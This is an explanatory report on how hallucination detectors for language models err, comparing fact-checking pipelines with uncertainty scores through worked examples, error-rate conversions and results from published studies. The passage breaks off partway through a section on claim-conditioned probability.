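# Missed hallucinations and false alarms: how fact-checking and uncertainty estimates err, and how to combine them

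## Two detectors and two kinds of error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and they have built hallucination detectors, which flag the statements in a model's answer that are probably wrong. Some detectors compare the answer with outside evidence, and others look for signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it. Both kinds make mistakes, and developers need to know which mistakes each one makes to choose between them or combine them.

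*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. The answer contains two claims, or statements that a detector can check separately. The first, that Murakami won the prize, is false because Jon Fosse won it. The second, that Murakami writes novels on those themes, is true. A detector should flag only the first claim, which is a hallucination. Letting it through is a miss (a false negative), and flagging the second claim is a false alarm (a false positive).

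Hallucination here means a factually wrong statement presented as fact. This excludes an answer such as "I don't know", or a guess that the model marks as a guess. Papers often don't make this distinction. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had.

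"Factually wrong" does not cover unfaithfulness to a document that the user supplied. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness errors, which depart from the user's instructions or text. An unfaithful reply can still be true. Liu and colleagues imagine a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) has a related category, "Extrinsic Correct", for correct information that the source text does not support. Flagging such a statement is right for a detector of unfaithfulness but a false alarm for a detector of factual errors. Many published error rates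 come from tests against a supplied document, so some caution is needed when applying them to factual errors.

### Fact-checking, uncertainty scores and refinement

A fact-checker judges a claim against evidence from outside the model that wrote it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual steps: split the answer into individual facts, verify each one against external knowledge, and add up the results. For the Murakami answer, the checker would search for pages on the 2023 prize, find Fosse's name and mark the claim as refuted. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* that such a checker treats a sentence the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. Besides "supported" and "refuted", most fact-checkers have a third verdict, "not enough information",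 for claims that the retrieved text neither supports nor contradicts. Someone has to decide whether the system flags or passes these claims, and that choice strongly affects how many hallucinations it misses and how many false alarms it raises.

An uncertainty score is a number that should rise when the model is likely to be wrong. It needs no outside evidence. The program computes it from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, the agreement between repeated answers, or the model's internal activations. The score is high if the model names five different novelists when asked the Nobel question ten times, but low if it names Murakami every time, although that answer is just as false. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, put agreement between repeated answers in a separate category. This report groups it with the other uncertainty scores because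 both kinds draw on the generating model and, as they note, both struggle when that model is confidently wrong.

A method called fact-checking in the literature may be what this report calls an uncertainty score. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), for example, presents a method that uses the model's output and no external source.

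Uncertainty refinement means using an uncertainty score to set, adjust or overrule the verdict on a claim. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, built a small and concrete version. Their system cuts an answer into short units and computes two numbers for each. Entailment is the probability, according to a separate model, that a reference text supports the unit (GPT-4 supplies the reference text). Confidence is the average probability that the generating model gave to the unit's tokens. The system then takes a weighted average,

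refined score = α × entailment + (1 − α) × confidence,

and flags any unit that scores below 0.5. In their worked example, a phrase about the 2008 Beijing Olympics has an entailment of 0.011, a confidence of 0.111 and a refined score of 0.051, which implies an α of about 0.6. At that weight, a unit with entailment below about 0.17 gets flagged even if the model was fully confident, and a unit above about 0.83 passes even if confidence was zero. The uncertainty term changes the outcome only between those two values.

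### Measuring the errors

The standard measures are easier to follow with real counts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) tests a rule-based checker on 3,786 statements from 104 machine-written hospital discharge summaries. The checker compares the summaries with the patient's record. In the table, "false" means "not supported by the record", so a statement counted as false could still be true.

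| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 656 (caught) | 502 (false alarms) | 1,158 |
| Passed | 288 (misses) | 2,340 (correctly passed) | 2,628 |
| Total | 944 | 2,842 | 3,786 |

Four measures come out of these cells:

- Miss rate is the share of false claims that the detector passes: 288 of 944, or 30.5%.
- Recall is the share of false claims that it flags: 656 of 944, or 69.5%. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%.
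- False alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags: 502 of 2,842, or 17.7%.
- Precision is the share of flags that land on false claims: 656 of 1,158, or 56.6%.

The false alarm rate is the share of true statements that a checker flags, while precision is the share of its flags that are correct. This checker flags fewer than one in five true statements, but 43% of its flags are wrong because true statements outnumber false ones three to one.

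These figures differ from those in the paper because Zeba and colleagues count "supported" as the positive label. They report a precision of 0.8904 and a recall of 0.8234. Their 2,340 true positives are supported statements that the checker passed. Their 288 false positives are unsupported statements that it also passed, so they are misses. The other two counts follow from the paper's rates. A recall of 0.8234 means that 502 supported statements failed the check, and a specificity of 0.6949 (here the share of unsupported statements that the checker caught) means that it caught 656 of the 944.

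The conversion doesn't change the checker or its accuracy, which stays at 79.1%. But precision falls from 89.0% to 56.6%, and the F1 score, an average of precision and recall, falls from 0.856 to 0.624. Readers need the converted figures to judge how well the checker finds errors, because the paper's figures measure how far they can trust a statement that passed.

Other papers, such as *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), count hallucinations as positive. *VERGE* (Hooman, 2026), which extracts symptoms from clinical notes, uses "positive" to mean that the patient has the symptom. All error rates from here on count a flagged hallucination as positive and are converted where necessary.

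### Thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors give each claim a score and flag every claim whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a detector gives three false claims the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true claims the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.55, it flags only two of the false claims, so it makes one miss and no false alarms. With the threshold at 0.35, it flags all three false claims and the true claim scored 0.5, so it makes no misses and one false alarm.

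The same holds for any detector of this kind, because lowering the threshold can only add flags. Each added flag falls either on a false claim, which removes a miss, or on a true one, which adds a false alarm. Raising the threshold does the reverse. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) measured this tradeoff for detectors that read the internal states of four language models on medical questions. Adjusting the threshold to raise recall from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered precision. The loss varied a good deal by model. At the highest recall, precision was still near 0.74 for two of the four, but it was lower for Llama-3.1, with more false alarms.

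Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The example with six claims has nine pairs of one false and one true claim. The false claim scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

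AUROC is the same whether the threshold sits at 0.55, where the detector's only error is a miss, or at 0.35, where its only error is a false alarm. It measures how well a detector ranks claims and does not show which error the detector tends to make in use. Su and colleagues compare fact-checking and uncertainty estimation mainly by AUROC. On one set of open-domain questions, answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a fact-checker reached 0.754 and an uncertainty score 0.737, so the two rank the answers about equally well. These figures do not show whether either method would produce more misses than false alarms.

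### Two rival summaries

Su and colleagues also give the best-known account of how the two families differ, calling fact-checking a "precision-oriented anchor" and the model's own signals a "recall-oriented safety net". On this view, a fact-checker is usually right when it flags something but misses errors for which it finds no evidence, while an uncertainty score catches more errors but also flags many true claims.

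Other work fits parts of this pattern. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a simple check of whole news summaries against their source articles and found a precision of 0.833 but a recall of only 0.517. Alansari and Luqman report that scores based on word probabilities tend to flag too many outputs. Hooman used high uncertainty to flag 571 "no symptom" verdicts for review, and only 53 were wrong.

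Su and colleagues' evidence for the contrast is weaker than the wording suggests. It rests on selected cases, and in one of them the fact-checker finds no relevant passage and flags a true answer, which is a false alarm. Their statistics on how well the two families of detectors complement each other count right and wrong verdicts but don't separate misses from false alarms.

A fair amount of data supports the opposite summary, that fact-checkers catch most errors but flag too much, while uncertainty scores miss the errors that matter most. *Factored Verification* (2023) checked about a hundred verdicts by hand, agreed with every "supported" verdict, and estimated that about a third of the reported hallucinations were not real. *HalluDetect* (2025) tested two existing detectors on a legal chatbot and found recall of 0.97 and 0.98 but precision of only 0.31 and 0.28, largely because they flagged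 harmless suggestions and common-sense remarks. The verifier in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reached a recall of 0.858 at a precision of 0.401. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 606 flags on answers about cardiology guidelines. They confirmed 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier errors. The other 87 were differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

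*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that uncertainty-based methods can fail when a model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination methods and found that the detectors among them flag openly hesitant answers more often than confident errors. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) reports both false answers with high confidence and correct answers with low confidence, so the two accounts above can both be true, even of a single uncertainty score.

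For fact-checking, design choices explain at least part of the disagreement. In *Decomposed Entailment*, the recall of 0.517 came from judging a text as a whole. When the system judged claims separately and flagged the text if evidence confidently contradicted any of them, recall often reached 0.95 or more, but precision was more modest. How a system handles the verdict "not enough information" also affects which errors it makes. Flagging every such claim raises false alarms on true statements the system could not confirm, while passing them all misses false ones. A checker can also return this verdict when its search has succeeded. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced 34 claims that its checker had labelled this way although the reference annotations called them clearly supported or refuted. In 33 of the 34 cases, the checker had retrieved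 the complete evidence.

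## How fact-checking misses errors and flags true claims

A fact-checker usually works in four steps: it splits the answer into claims, writes a search query for each, retrieves passages, and has a language model (the judge) give the verdict. FActScore (2023) and SAFE (2024) set this pattern. FActScore reports the share of an answer's claims that a knowledge source supports, and Su and colleagues credit both systems with showing that language models can do the judging. An error at any of the four steps can cause a miss or a false alarm.

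### Splitting the answer

A claim can lose its meaning when the splitter separates it from the surrounding text. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) had ten annotators check 94 ChatGPT answers by hand, one step at a time. They give the example of an answer about Canada that says Queen Elizabeth II is also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms. "Other" means "other than Canada", but this is unclear when the claim is read alone. A checker that finds a page counting 16 realms could flag the claim, although the two figures agree once Canada is counted.

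According to *TriQua* (2026), a splitter has to resolve pronouns, descriptions such as "the company", relative times and places, and comparisons. If it resolves one of these wrongly, the checker verifies a statement that the model never made, so it may flag the model's original statement when it is true or pass it when it is false.

Splitting a text into too few claims mostly leads to missed errors. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that Elon Musk is the founder, CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX, where the retrieved sentence confirms only that he is CEO. If one of the other two parts were wrong, a judge that accepted partial support would still pass the whole claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this pattern recurs among its own method's errors.

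Fact-checking can miss false statements by filtering them out before it searches for evidence. The pipeline in *Factcheck-Bench* first sets aside opinions and other sentences that need no checking. In one test, ChatGPT did this sorting and wrongly set aside 46 of the 277 sentences that contained factual claims, so the pipeline would miss any errors in those 46.

Showing the judge the whole answer restores lost context, but it can also bias the judge towards labelling claims "supported". *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,738 claims from Japanese-language model answers. Each judge already had the passage that settled the claim. Adding the question and the full answer raised the share of claims that one open model, LLM-jp-4, labelled "supported" from 54% to 93%, even though it was instructed to judge only the target claim. Since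 250 of the claims were false, LLM-jp-4 must have labelled at least about half of these "supported". The other three open models showed the same bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. For a small judge, then, adding this context removes some false alarms but causes many more misses.

### Finding the evidence

The wording of the search query shifts the balance between missed hallucinations and false alarms. *KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of query on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one hallucinated answer. A specific query repeats the answer's details ("Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?"), and a general query leaves them out ("Who composed the score for 'Star Wars'?"). In one version of the system, specific queries caught 57% of the hallucinated answers and passed 64% of the correct ones, while general queries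 caught about 66% and passed 59%.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong name in the query brings back irrelevant pages, which don't help the judge refute the answer, while a correct name helps the search find the page that confirms it. Running both queries and pooling the results did better than either query alone, catching 68% of wrong answers and passing 66% of correct ones.

Su and colleagues give one example of each error when the search fails. In the first, a user asks who plays Cindy Lou Who in the Grinch, and the model correctly names Taylor Momsen, who had the part in the 2000 film. The search returns nothing relevant about Momsen, and the checker flags the answer. In the second, a user asks where the theme song of the television series S.W.A.T. came from, and the model credits Michel Legrand and Al Burton instead of Barry De Vorzon, who wrote it. The search again returns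 nothing relevant, but the checker passes the answer.

Once the search found the right passage, the checker judged both answers correctly. Su and colleagues conclude that a judge without evidence is erratic, sometimes too sceptical and sometimes too trusting. The two cases show that both errors happen, but not which is more common. They attribute some failed searches to mismatched keywords when the checker searches with the question alone. Adding the model's answer to the query improved the AUROC of their LLM-based checker in nine of twelve combinations of dataset and answering model, though often only slightly.

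Automatic search often fails to find the evidence needed to check a claim. In *Factcheck-Bench*, the annotators could not settle 222 of 661 claims from the passages the automatic search had returned. After searching by hand, they found that 125 of the 222 were true and 76 were false, and they still could not decide 21. The automatic search had therefore failed for about 26% of all the true claims in the set and 48% of the false ones. The failure rate may be higher for false claims because people write about things that happened and seldom publish a page denying something a language model has just made up.

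A larger or better source helps only partly. Niwa and colleagues gave their annotators an average of nine pages per claim, from government sites, newspapers, companies and other vetted sources. Only two of the 1,913 claims had no page. Even so, the annotators labelled 29.2% of the claims "not enough information", more than twice the 13.1% they labelled false. Most of these unresolved claims had pages, but the pages did not contain enough information to settle them.

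The share of claims that can't be verified grows for obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that a language model had written from memory. As the articles moved further from the starting subject, the share of claims that the audit confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it found false stayed below 2%, and the rest were unverifiable. Unverifiable claims may also be false, so these figures don't establish *LLMPEDIA*'s conclusion that the model is not asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

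A fact-checker can do worse when it finds a related page than when it finds nothing. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same checker, built on a small open model, with only a few dozen passages picked by human annotators and then with a full copy of Wikipedia. The test included 65 claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. The checker correctly answered "not enough information" for 49 of them with the small collection, which often had nothing on the subject, but for only 14 with all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors were confident verdicts of "supported" or "refuted", based on pages about the right subject that did not settle the claim.

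*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a checker bases its verdict on a passage about the wrong person or property. A second model that reviews the verdict can't fix this, because its input doesn't include the passage it needs.

Outdated pages also cause both misses and false alarms. After a company changes its chief executive, an old page can confirm the false claim that the previous one still holds the job, which produces a miss, or contradict a true claim about the successor, which produces a false alarm. *Distill and Align Decomposition* names outdated web evidence as a significant source of error for time-sensitive claims. Niwa and colleagues judged that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. When they told the judge the date on which they had collected the evidence, the scores of three of the six models changed significantly.

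### Judging the evidence

A judge still makes mistakes when it is given the right passage. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the deciding passage and the date, and the best, GPT-5.1, reached a macro-F1 of 0.776 (the average of the F1 scores for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", with a maximum of 1). When the models had to read the full page, all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary details, although the gap was statistically significant for only three.

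Fact-checking systems are often too cautious. In 15 of the 33 cases where Pavlíček and colleagues' checker answered "not enough information" despite having the complete evidence, the judge itself had not reached a verdict. For example, it had a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but did not treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. In four other cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The human annotators counted such stories as refuted, while the judge answered that the passages did not address the event itself.

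In the other 18 cases, the judge gave a verdict and the program overruled it, using rules meant to stop the checker from asserting things it can't back up. One rule triggers a second review when a claim reports what somebody said. It detects such claims by words such as "said" and "declared", but it was also triggered by the claim that "35% of revenue goes to states", because "states" was treated as a verb. This review blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right. On 100 real-world claims, the rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

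The rules did catch five errors in which the judge labelled a false claim "supported" after concluding in its written reasoning that the claim was "refuted". Without the rules, all five would have been misses. The program replaced these verdicts with "not enough information", so whether they still count as misses depends on what the system does with that label. Pavlíček and colleagues found similar contradictions in eight of the ten judge models they compared.

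The ten judges also differed widely in how often they answered "not enough information". They gave this verdict on between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. Larger models did not consistently give it less often. Among three Qwen models, the smallest gave it 17 times, the middle one 37 and the largest 28. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the evidence in this comparison was complete, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable.

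Overly strict checking can also cause false alarms. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, to check claims based on statistical tables. Llama 3.3 often marked a claim false if it rounded a number at all, until the researchers changed the prompt. Small rounding differences also caused most of Qwen3's "false" verdicts.

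### Measured misses and false alarms

Few studies report misses and false alarms separately. *Factcheck-Bench* does, by giving recall for true and false claims. Its results are shown below, converted to miss and false alarm rates.

| Checker | Evidence | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Wikipedia | 44% | 26% |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA | Web | 44% | 20% |
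| GPT-3.5 | Wikipedia | 40% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | Web | 38% | 26% |
| Perplexity.ai | Web | 24% | 27% |

The table leaves out a sixth checker, which Wang and colleagues built on GPT-4, because its published figures are inconsistent. Its recall on true and false claims implies a precision of about 0.39, but the paper reports 0.52.

Four of the five checkers missed a larger share of false claims than they flagged of true ones. But true claims outnumbered false ones by about four to one, so most flagged claims were true, and precision was only between 0.31 and 0.40. The models are from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better on the same claims.

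Pavlíček and colleagues more recently tested a checker on 100 real-world claims, using archived web pages. It gave the right verdict for 20 of the 66 refuted claims and 14 of the 21 supported ones. If the checker flags only claims it labels "refuted", it misses 46 of 66, or 70%. If it flags everything except claims it labels "supported", it raises false alarms on 7 of 21, or 33%. These rates are weak evidence about the best current systems, because the sample is small, people rather than language models made the claims, and the model that judges them has only nine billion parameters. But the results show how poorly a checker can perform when it has to find its own evidence on the web.

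It is less clear which error better evidence reduces more, but results from two papers suggest it is false alarms. In *Factcheck-Bench*, searching the web instead of Wikipedia cut false alarms by six or seven percentage points but misses by two at most. *KnowHalu* reports a similar pattern for its best system using the open model Starling-7B. When given the correct passages instead of searching Wikipedia, the system passed 89% of correct answers, up from 76%, and caught 73% of hallucinations, up from 69%.

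Pavlíček and colleagues found that giving their checker evidence written up by annotators helped it more with refuted claims than with supported ones. It went from judging 20 of the 66 refuted claims correctly to 42, and from 14 of the 21 supported claims to 17. One possible reason is that the annotators' notes sometimes included a professional fact-checker's conclusion, which makes a false claim much easier to refute than a raw web page does.

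### Contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim is contradicted if the evidence shows it to be false. It is unsupported if the evidence doesn't show it to be true, including when no relevant evidence exists. Every contradicted claim is therefore unsupported, but many unsupported claims are true.

Definitions of hallucination often don't distinguish false claims from unsupported ones. Alansari and Luqman, for example, count text as hallucinated if it is inaccurate or if external evidence does not support it.

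Some detection scores build the same confusion into their arithmetic. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, compares six detection methods on 600 answers from four small language models. One method retrieves five passages for each claim and computes how well the best of them supports it:

support = the highest value, across the five passages, of (probability that the passage entails the claim) × (relevance of the passage)

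The hallucination score for the whole answer is then

score = 1 − average support across its claims.

Suppose an answer has four claims, each with a support of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.10. If the support for one claim drops to zero, the score rises to 0.325. The increase is the same whether a passage contradicts the claim or the search finds nothing about it, because the formula has no term for contradiction. An answer about an obscure but real person could therefore score as badly as an answer full of errors.

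Elsewhere in the same paper, Cherif uses a separate quality measure with one term for claims that contradict verified facts and another for claims that can't be traced to any source. The retrieval score needs a similar split before anyone can treat it as evidence that a claim is false.

In Cherif's experiments, the score barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones and was slightly higher on average for correct answers. Cherif reversed the score before comparing the methods, and attributes the problem to the unusual outputs of very small models. The experiments don't show how much of the problem came from missing evidence.

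### What to do when there is no evidence

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a checker receives 100 false claims and 900 true ones, and its search finds evidence about 70% of each. Among those claims, it misses 10% of the false ones and flags 3% of the true ones.

The search finds evidence on 70 false claims, and the checker catches 63 of them. It also finds evidence on 630 true claims, and the checker wrongly flags about 19. That leaves 300 claims without evidence, 30 false and 270 true. The system can either pass or flag all of these.

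| Policy for claims without evidence | False claims caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 63 | 37 | about 19 | 77% |
| Flag | 93 | 7 | about 289 | 24% |

Both rows use the same search and judge, but the checker fits Su and colleagues' summary of fact-checking under the first policy and the opposite summary under the second. If a study reports only one row, its results reflect the policy as much as the checker.

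Flagging the 300 claims catches 30 more false ones but adds 270 false alarms, or nine for each additional false claim caught. Picking 300 claims at random would do no worse, because the example assumes that evidence is missing equally often for true and false claims. The *Factcheck-Bench* figures suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic. If the search fails for 48% of false claims and 26% of true ones, flagging the claims without evidence catches 48 more false ones and adds 234 false alarms, or about five for each additional false claim caught. Missing evidence is then a weak sign that a claim is false, but most of the claims flagged for it are still true.

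*KnowHalu* provides real data for the same comparison because it reports how often its system answered "inconclusive". The version that used specific queries flagged 57.4% of the hallucinated answers, passed 22.8% and was inconclusive on 19.8%. It passed 64.1% of the correct answers, flagged 17.3% and was inconclusive on 18.6%. Passing the inconclusive answers gives a miss rate of 42.6% and a false alarm rate of 17.3%. Flagging them instead lowers the miss rate to 22.8% but raises the false alarm rate to 35.9%. Some of the hallucinated answers in this test are true but unhelpful, such as "European languages" for the main language of Barcelona, so the miss rates don't measure only missed factual errors.

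Flagging claims that are missing from the source makes more sense when the source is complete. In a second test, on summaries, Zhang and colleagues treated any detail missing from the original document as a hallucination, since a summary should add nothing to the document. But a true claim can easily be missing from both Wikipedia and the web.

Missing evidence can support a claim that something did not happen. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had to judge a claim that Japan's weather agency had not announced extreme heat for April 2024. Their instructions were to label such a claim "supported" if none of the pages mentioned an announcement, because no page would report one that was never made. Flagging every claim that lacks evidence would cause false alarms on true claims of this kind.

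When a search finds no evidence for a claim, a system can also use other information to judge it. Su and colleagues' fallback rule uses an uncertainty score, so it works only as well as that score can tell true claims from false ones.

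## Why uncertainty scores flag true statements

A language model can spread its probability over many alternatives even when what it writes is true. There may be several ways to word a sentence, several facts to mention next, or several correct answers. An uncertainty score that counts all of this variation as doubt about the facts will flag true statements, so the number of false alarms depends heavily on which kinds of variation the formula includes.

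### How the main scores work

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The simplest scores work directly on these numbers. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, define length-normalised entropy in two steps. The first averages the log-probability of an answer's tokens:

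log-probability per token = (1/L) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the answer. The second step samples B answers to the same question, averages the result over them and reverses the sign:

length-normalised entropy = −(1/B) × Σ (log-probability per token)

If every token has a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.11. If every token has a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

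Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning instead. The program samples several answers and groups those that mean the same, with the help of an entailment model (a model that judges whether one text follows from another). Two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other. In the simplest version, which *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* lists as discrete semantic entropy, the probability p of a meaning is the share of answers in its group:

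semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Another approach compares each claim with the other sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT (2023) is a well-known example, and Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, give a formula of this type:

agreement = (1/m) × Σ e / (e + c)

Here m is the number of sampled answers, e is the probability that a sampled answer entails the claim, and c is the probability that it contradicts the claim. The uncertainty is 1 minus the agreement.

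A program can also ask the model to rate its own claim. In a method called P(True), it shows the model the claim, asks whether the claim is true, and reads off the probability that the reply begins with "True":

uncertainty = 1 − P("True")

A variant asks the model to write its confidence as a number.

The last group of scores reads the model's internal states. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, name SAPLMA (2023) as one of the first. It trains a small neural network, f, on statements with known labels. The network takes the activations, h, of one of the language model's layers and returns a probability of error:

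uncertainty = σ(f(h))

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Because these scores are trained on labels, they can learn to ignore harmless variation. The other formulas aren't trained on labels, so any correction for harmless variation has to be built into them.

### Ten answers with one meaning

Suppose a user asks who directed the 1939 western Stagecoach. The program samples ten answers, and all ten are correct but differ in wording: "John Ford", "It was John Ford", "John Ford directed it", and so on. Each string makes up a tenth of the sample, so the entropy over strings is

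−10 × (0.1 × ln 0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30

This is the highest value that ten answers can produce. But all ten answers have the same meaning, so they form one group with p = 1, and the semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

Now suppose the model is unsure. Six answers name John Ford, three name Howard Hawks and one names John Huston, and again no two use the same words. The entropy over strings is still 2.30, while the semantic entropy is

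−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

No threshold on the entropy over strings could flag the second set of answers without flagging the first. Length-normalised entropy is less crude because it uses the token probabilities, but it has the same weakness. If the model gives "directed" and "made" a probability of 0.5 each, that token adds 0.69 to the sum whichever word the model writes, even if the model always names John Ford.

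### Uncertainty that has nothing to do with error

In four real examples from Su and colleagues, the uncertainty detector correctly passed two short answers and wrongly flagged two longer ones. The short answers said that the United States has 50 states and that the water cycle is also called the "hydrologic cycle". One longer answer said that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation, and added that Nirvana's drummer, Dave Grohl, formed Foo Fighters in 1994. The other named John Ford as the director of Stagecoach, and added that the film ranks among the greatest westerns.

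Su and colleagues attribute the high uncertainty to phrasing, arguing that the model was sure of the fact but had many ways to express it. That is plausible, but the longer answers also contain extra claims, and the model could have chosen different ones, such as the band's home city. It may also have been less sure of the extra claims than of the answer itself. Four examples are too few to separate these causes.

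*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* distinguishes three choices a model may be making when it writes a biography: which synonym to use ("art" or "painting"), which kind of information to give (the year someone graduated or the subject they studied), and which of several competing facts to state (painting, acting or sculpture). Only the last choice affects whether the claim is true.

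A model's answers can also vary without any being wrong when a question has several correct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of naming one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. If five sampled answers are "Royalists" and five are "Parliamentarians", all ten are correct, but the semantic entropy is 0.69. It would be the same if the answers were split evenly between one right answer and one wrong one.

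To measure the effect, *Why Don't You Know?* introduced 539 questions in three matched versions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. It tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. Its main metric is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system rejects the most uncertain ones. A random ranking of the answers scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

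All 16 scores did worse on questions with several correct answers. The PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and that of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. The extra correct answers raised the uncertainty of answers that were right, which causes false alarms.

*MAQA* (2024), by contrast, found that scores based on entropy and consistency still work well when a question has several answers. The phrasing of the questions may explain the difference. *MAQA*'s questions usually ask for all the correct answers, so a model that knows them can give the same list every time, whereas the rewritten questions in *Why Don't You Know?* ask for any one correct answer, so a model that knows them all may give a different one each time.

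Ambiguous questions have a similar effect. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "dyslexia" and "anagram" are reasonable replies. The error rate rose with semantic entropy on clear questions, but on ambiguous ones it was about the same whether the entropy was low or high. Even in TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions that looks unambiguous, about 16% of the questions are ambiguous.

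Ambiguity can also cause misses. *Why Don't You Know?* found that its vague questions made uncertainty scores too low. The two papers grade answers differently. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept any listed answer, so high uncertainty about a correct one is a false alarm. *Why Don't You Know?* counts any definite answer to a vague question as wrong because the model should have asked what the user meant. Low uncertainty about such an answer is therefore a miss.

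### Removing the wording

Semantic entropy removes the effect of differences in wording, and several results suggest that this helps a lot. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy on four sets of questions. Semantic entropy raised the average AUROC from 0.616 to 0.759 for Llama-2-7b, from 0.657 to 0.750 for Llama-2-13b and from 0.637 to 0.774 for Mistral-7b. The largest gain for Llama-2-7b was on biomedical questions, where length-normalised entropy scored 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, and semantic entropy scored 0.843.

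In Su and colleagues' tests, by contrast, semantic entropy had a lower AUROC than length-normalised entropy in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, and its AUROC was often close to 0.5. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that grouping by meaning fails for longer answers. For example, one sampled answer might say that Foo Fighters formed first and that Dave Grohl founded the band, while another says that Foo Fighters formed first and come from Seattle. Both answer the question the same way, but neither follows from the other, so they go into separate groups. If ten answers each add a different fact, the semantic entropy is 2.30 again.

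### Removing the choice of what to mention

Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP), which *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* introduced in 2024, removes both the wording and the choice of what to mention. For each word in a claim, the program takes up to ten of the model's most likely alternatives and puts each one in the word's place. An entailment model then compares the new text with the original. If the new text entails the original, the alternative has the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative is a competing fact. If it does neither, it belongs to a different kind of claim, and the program ignores it. The formula is

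CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(competing fact)]

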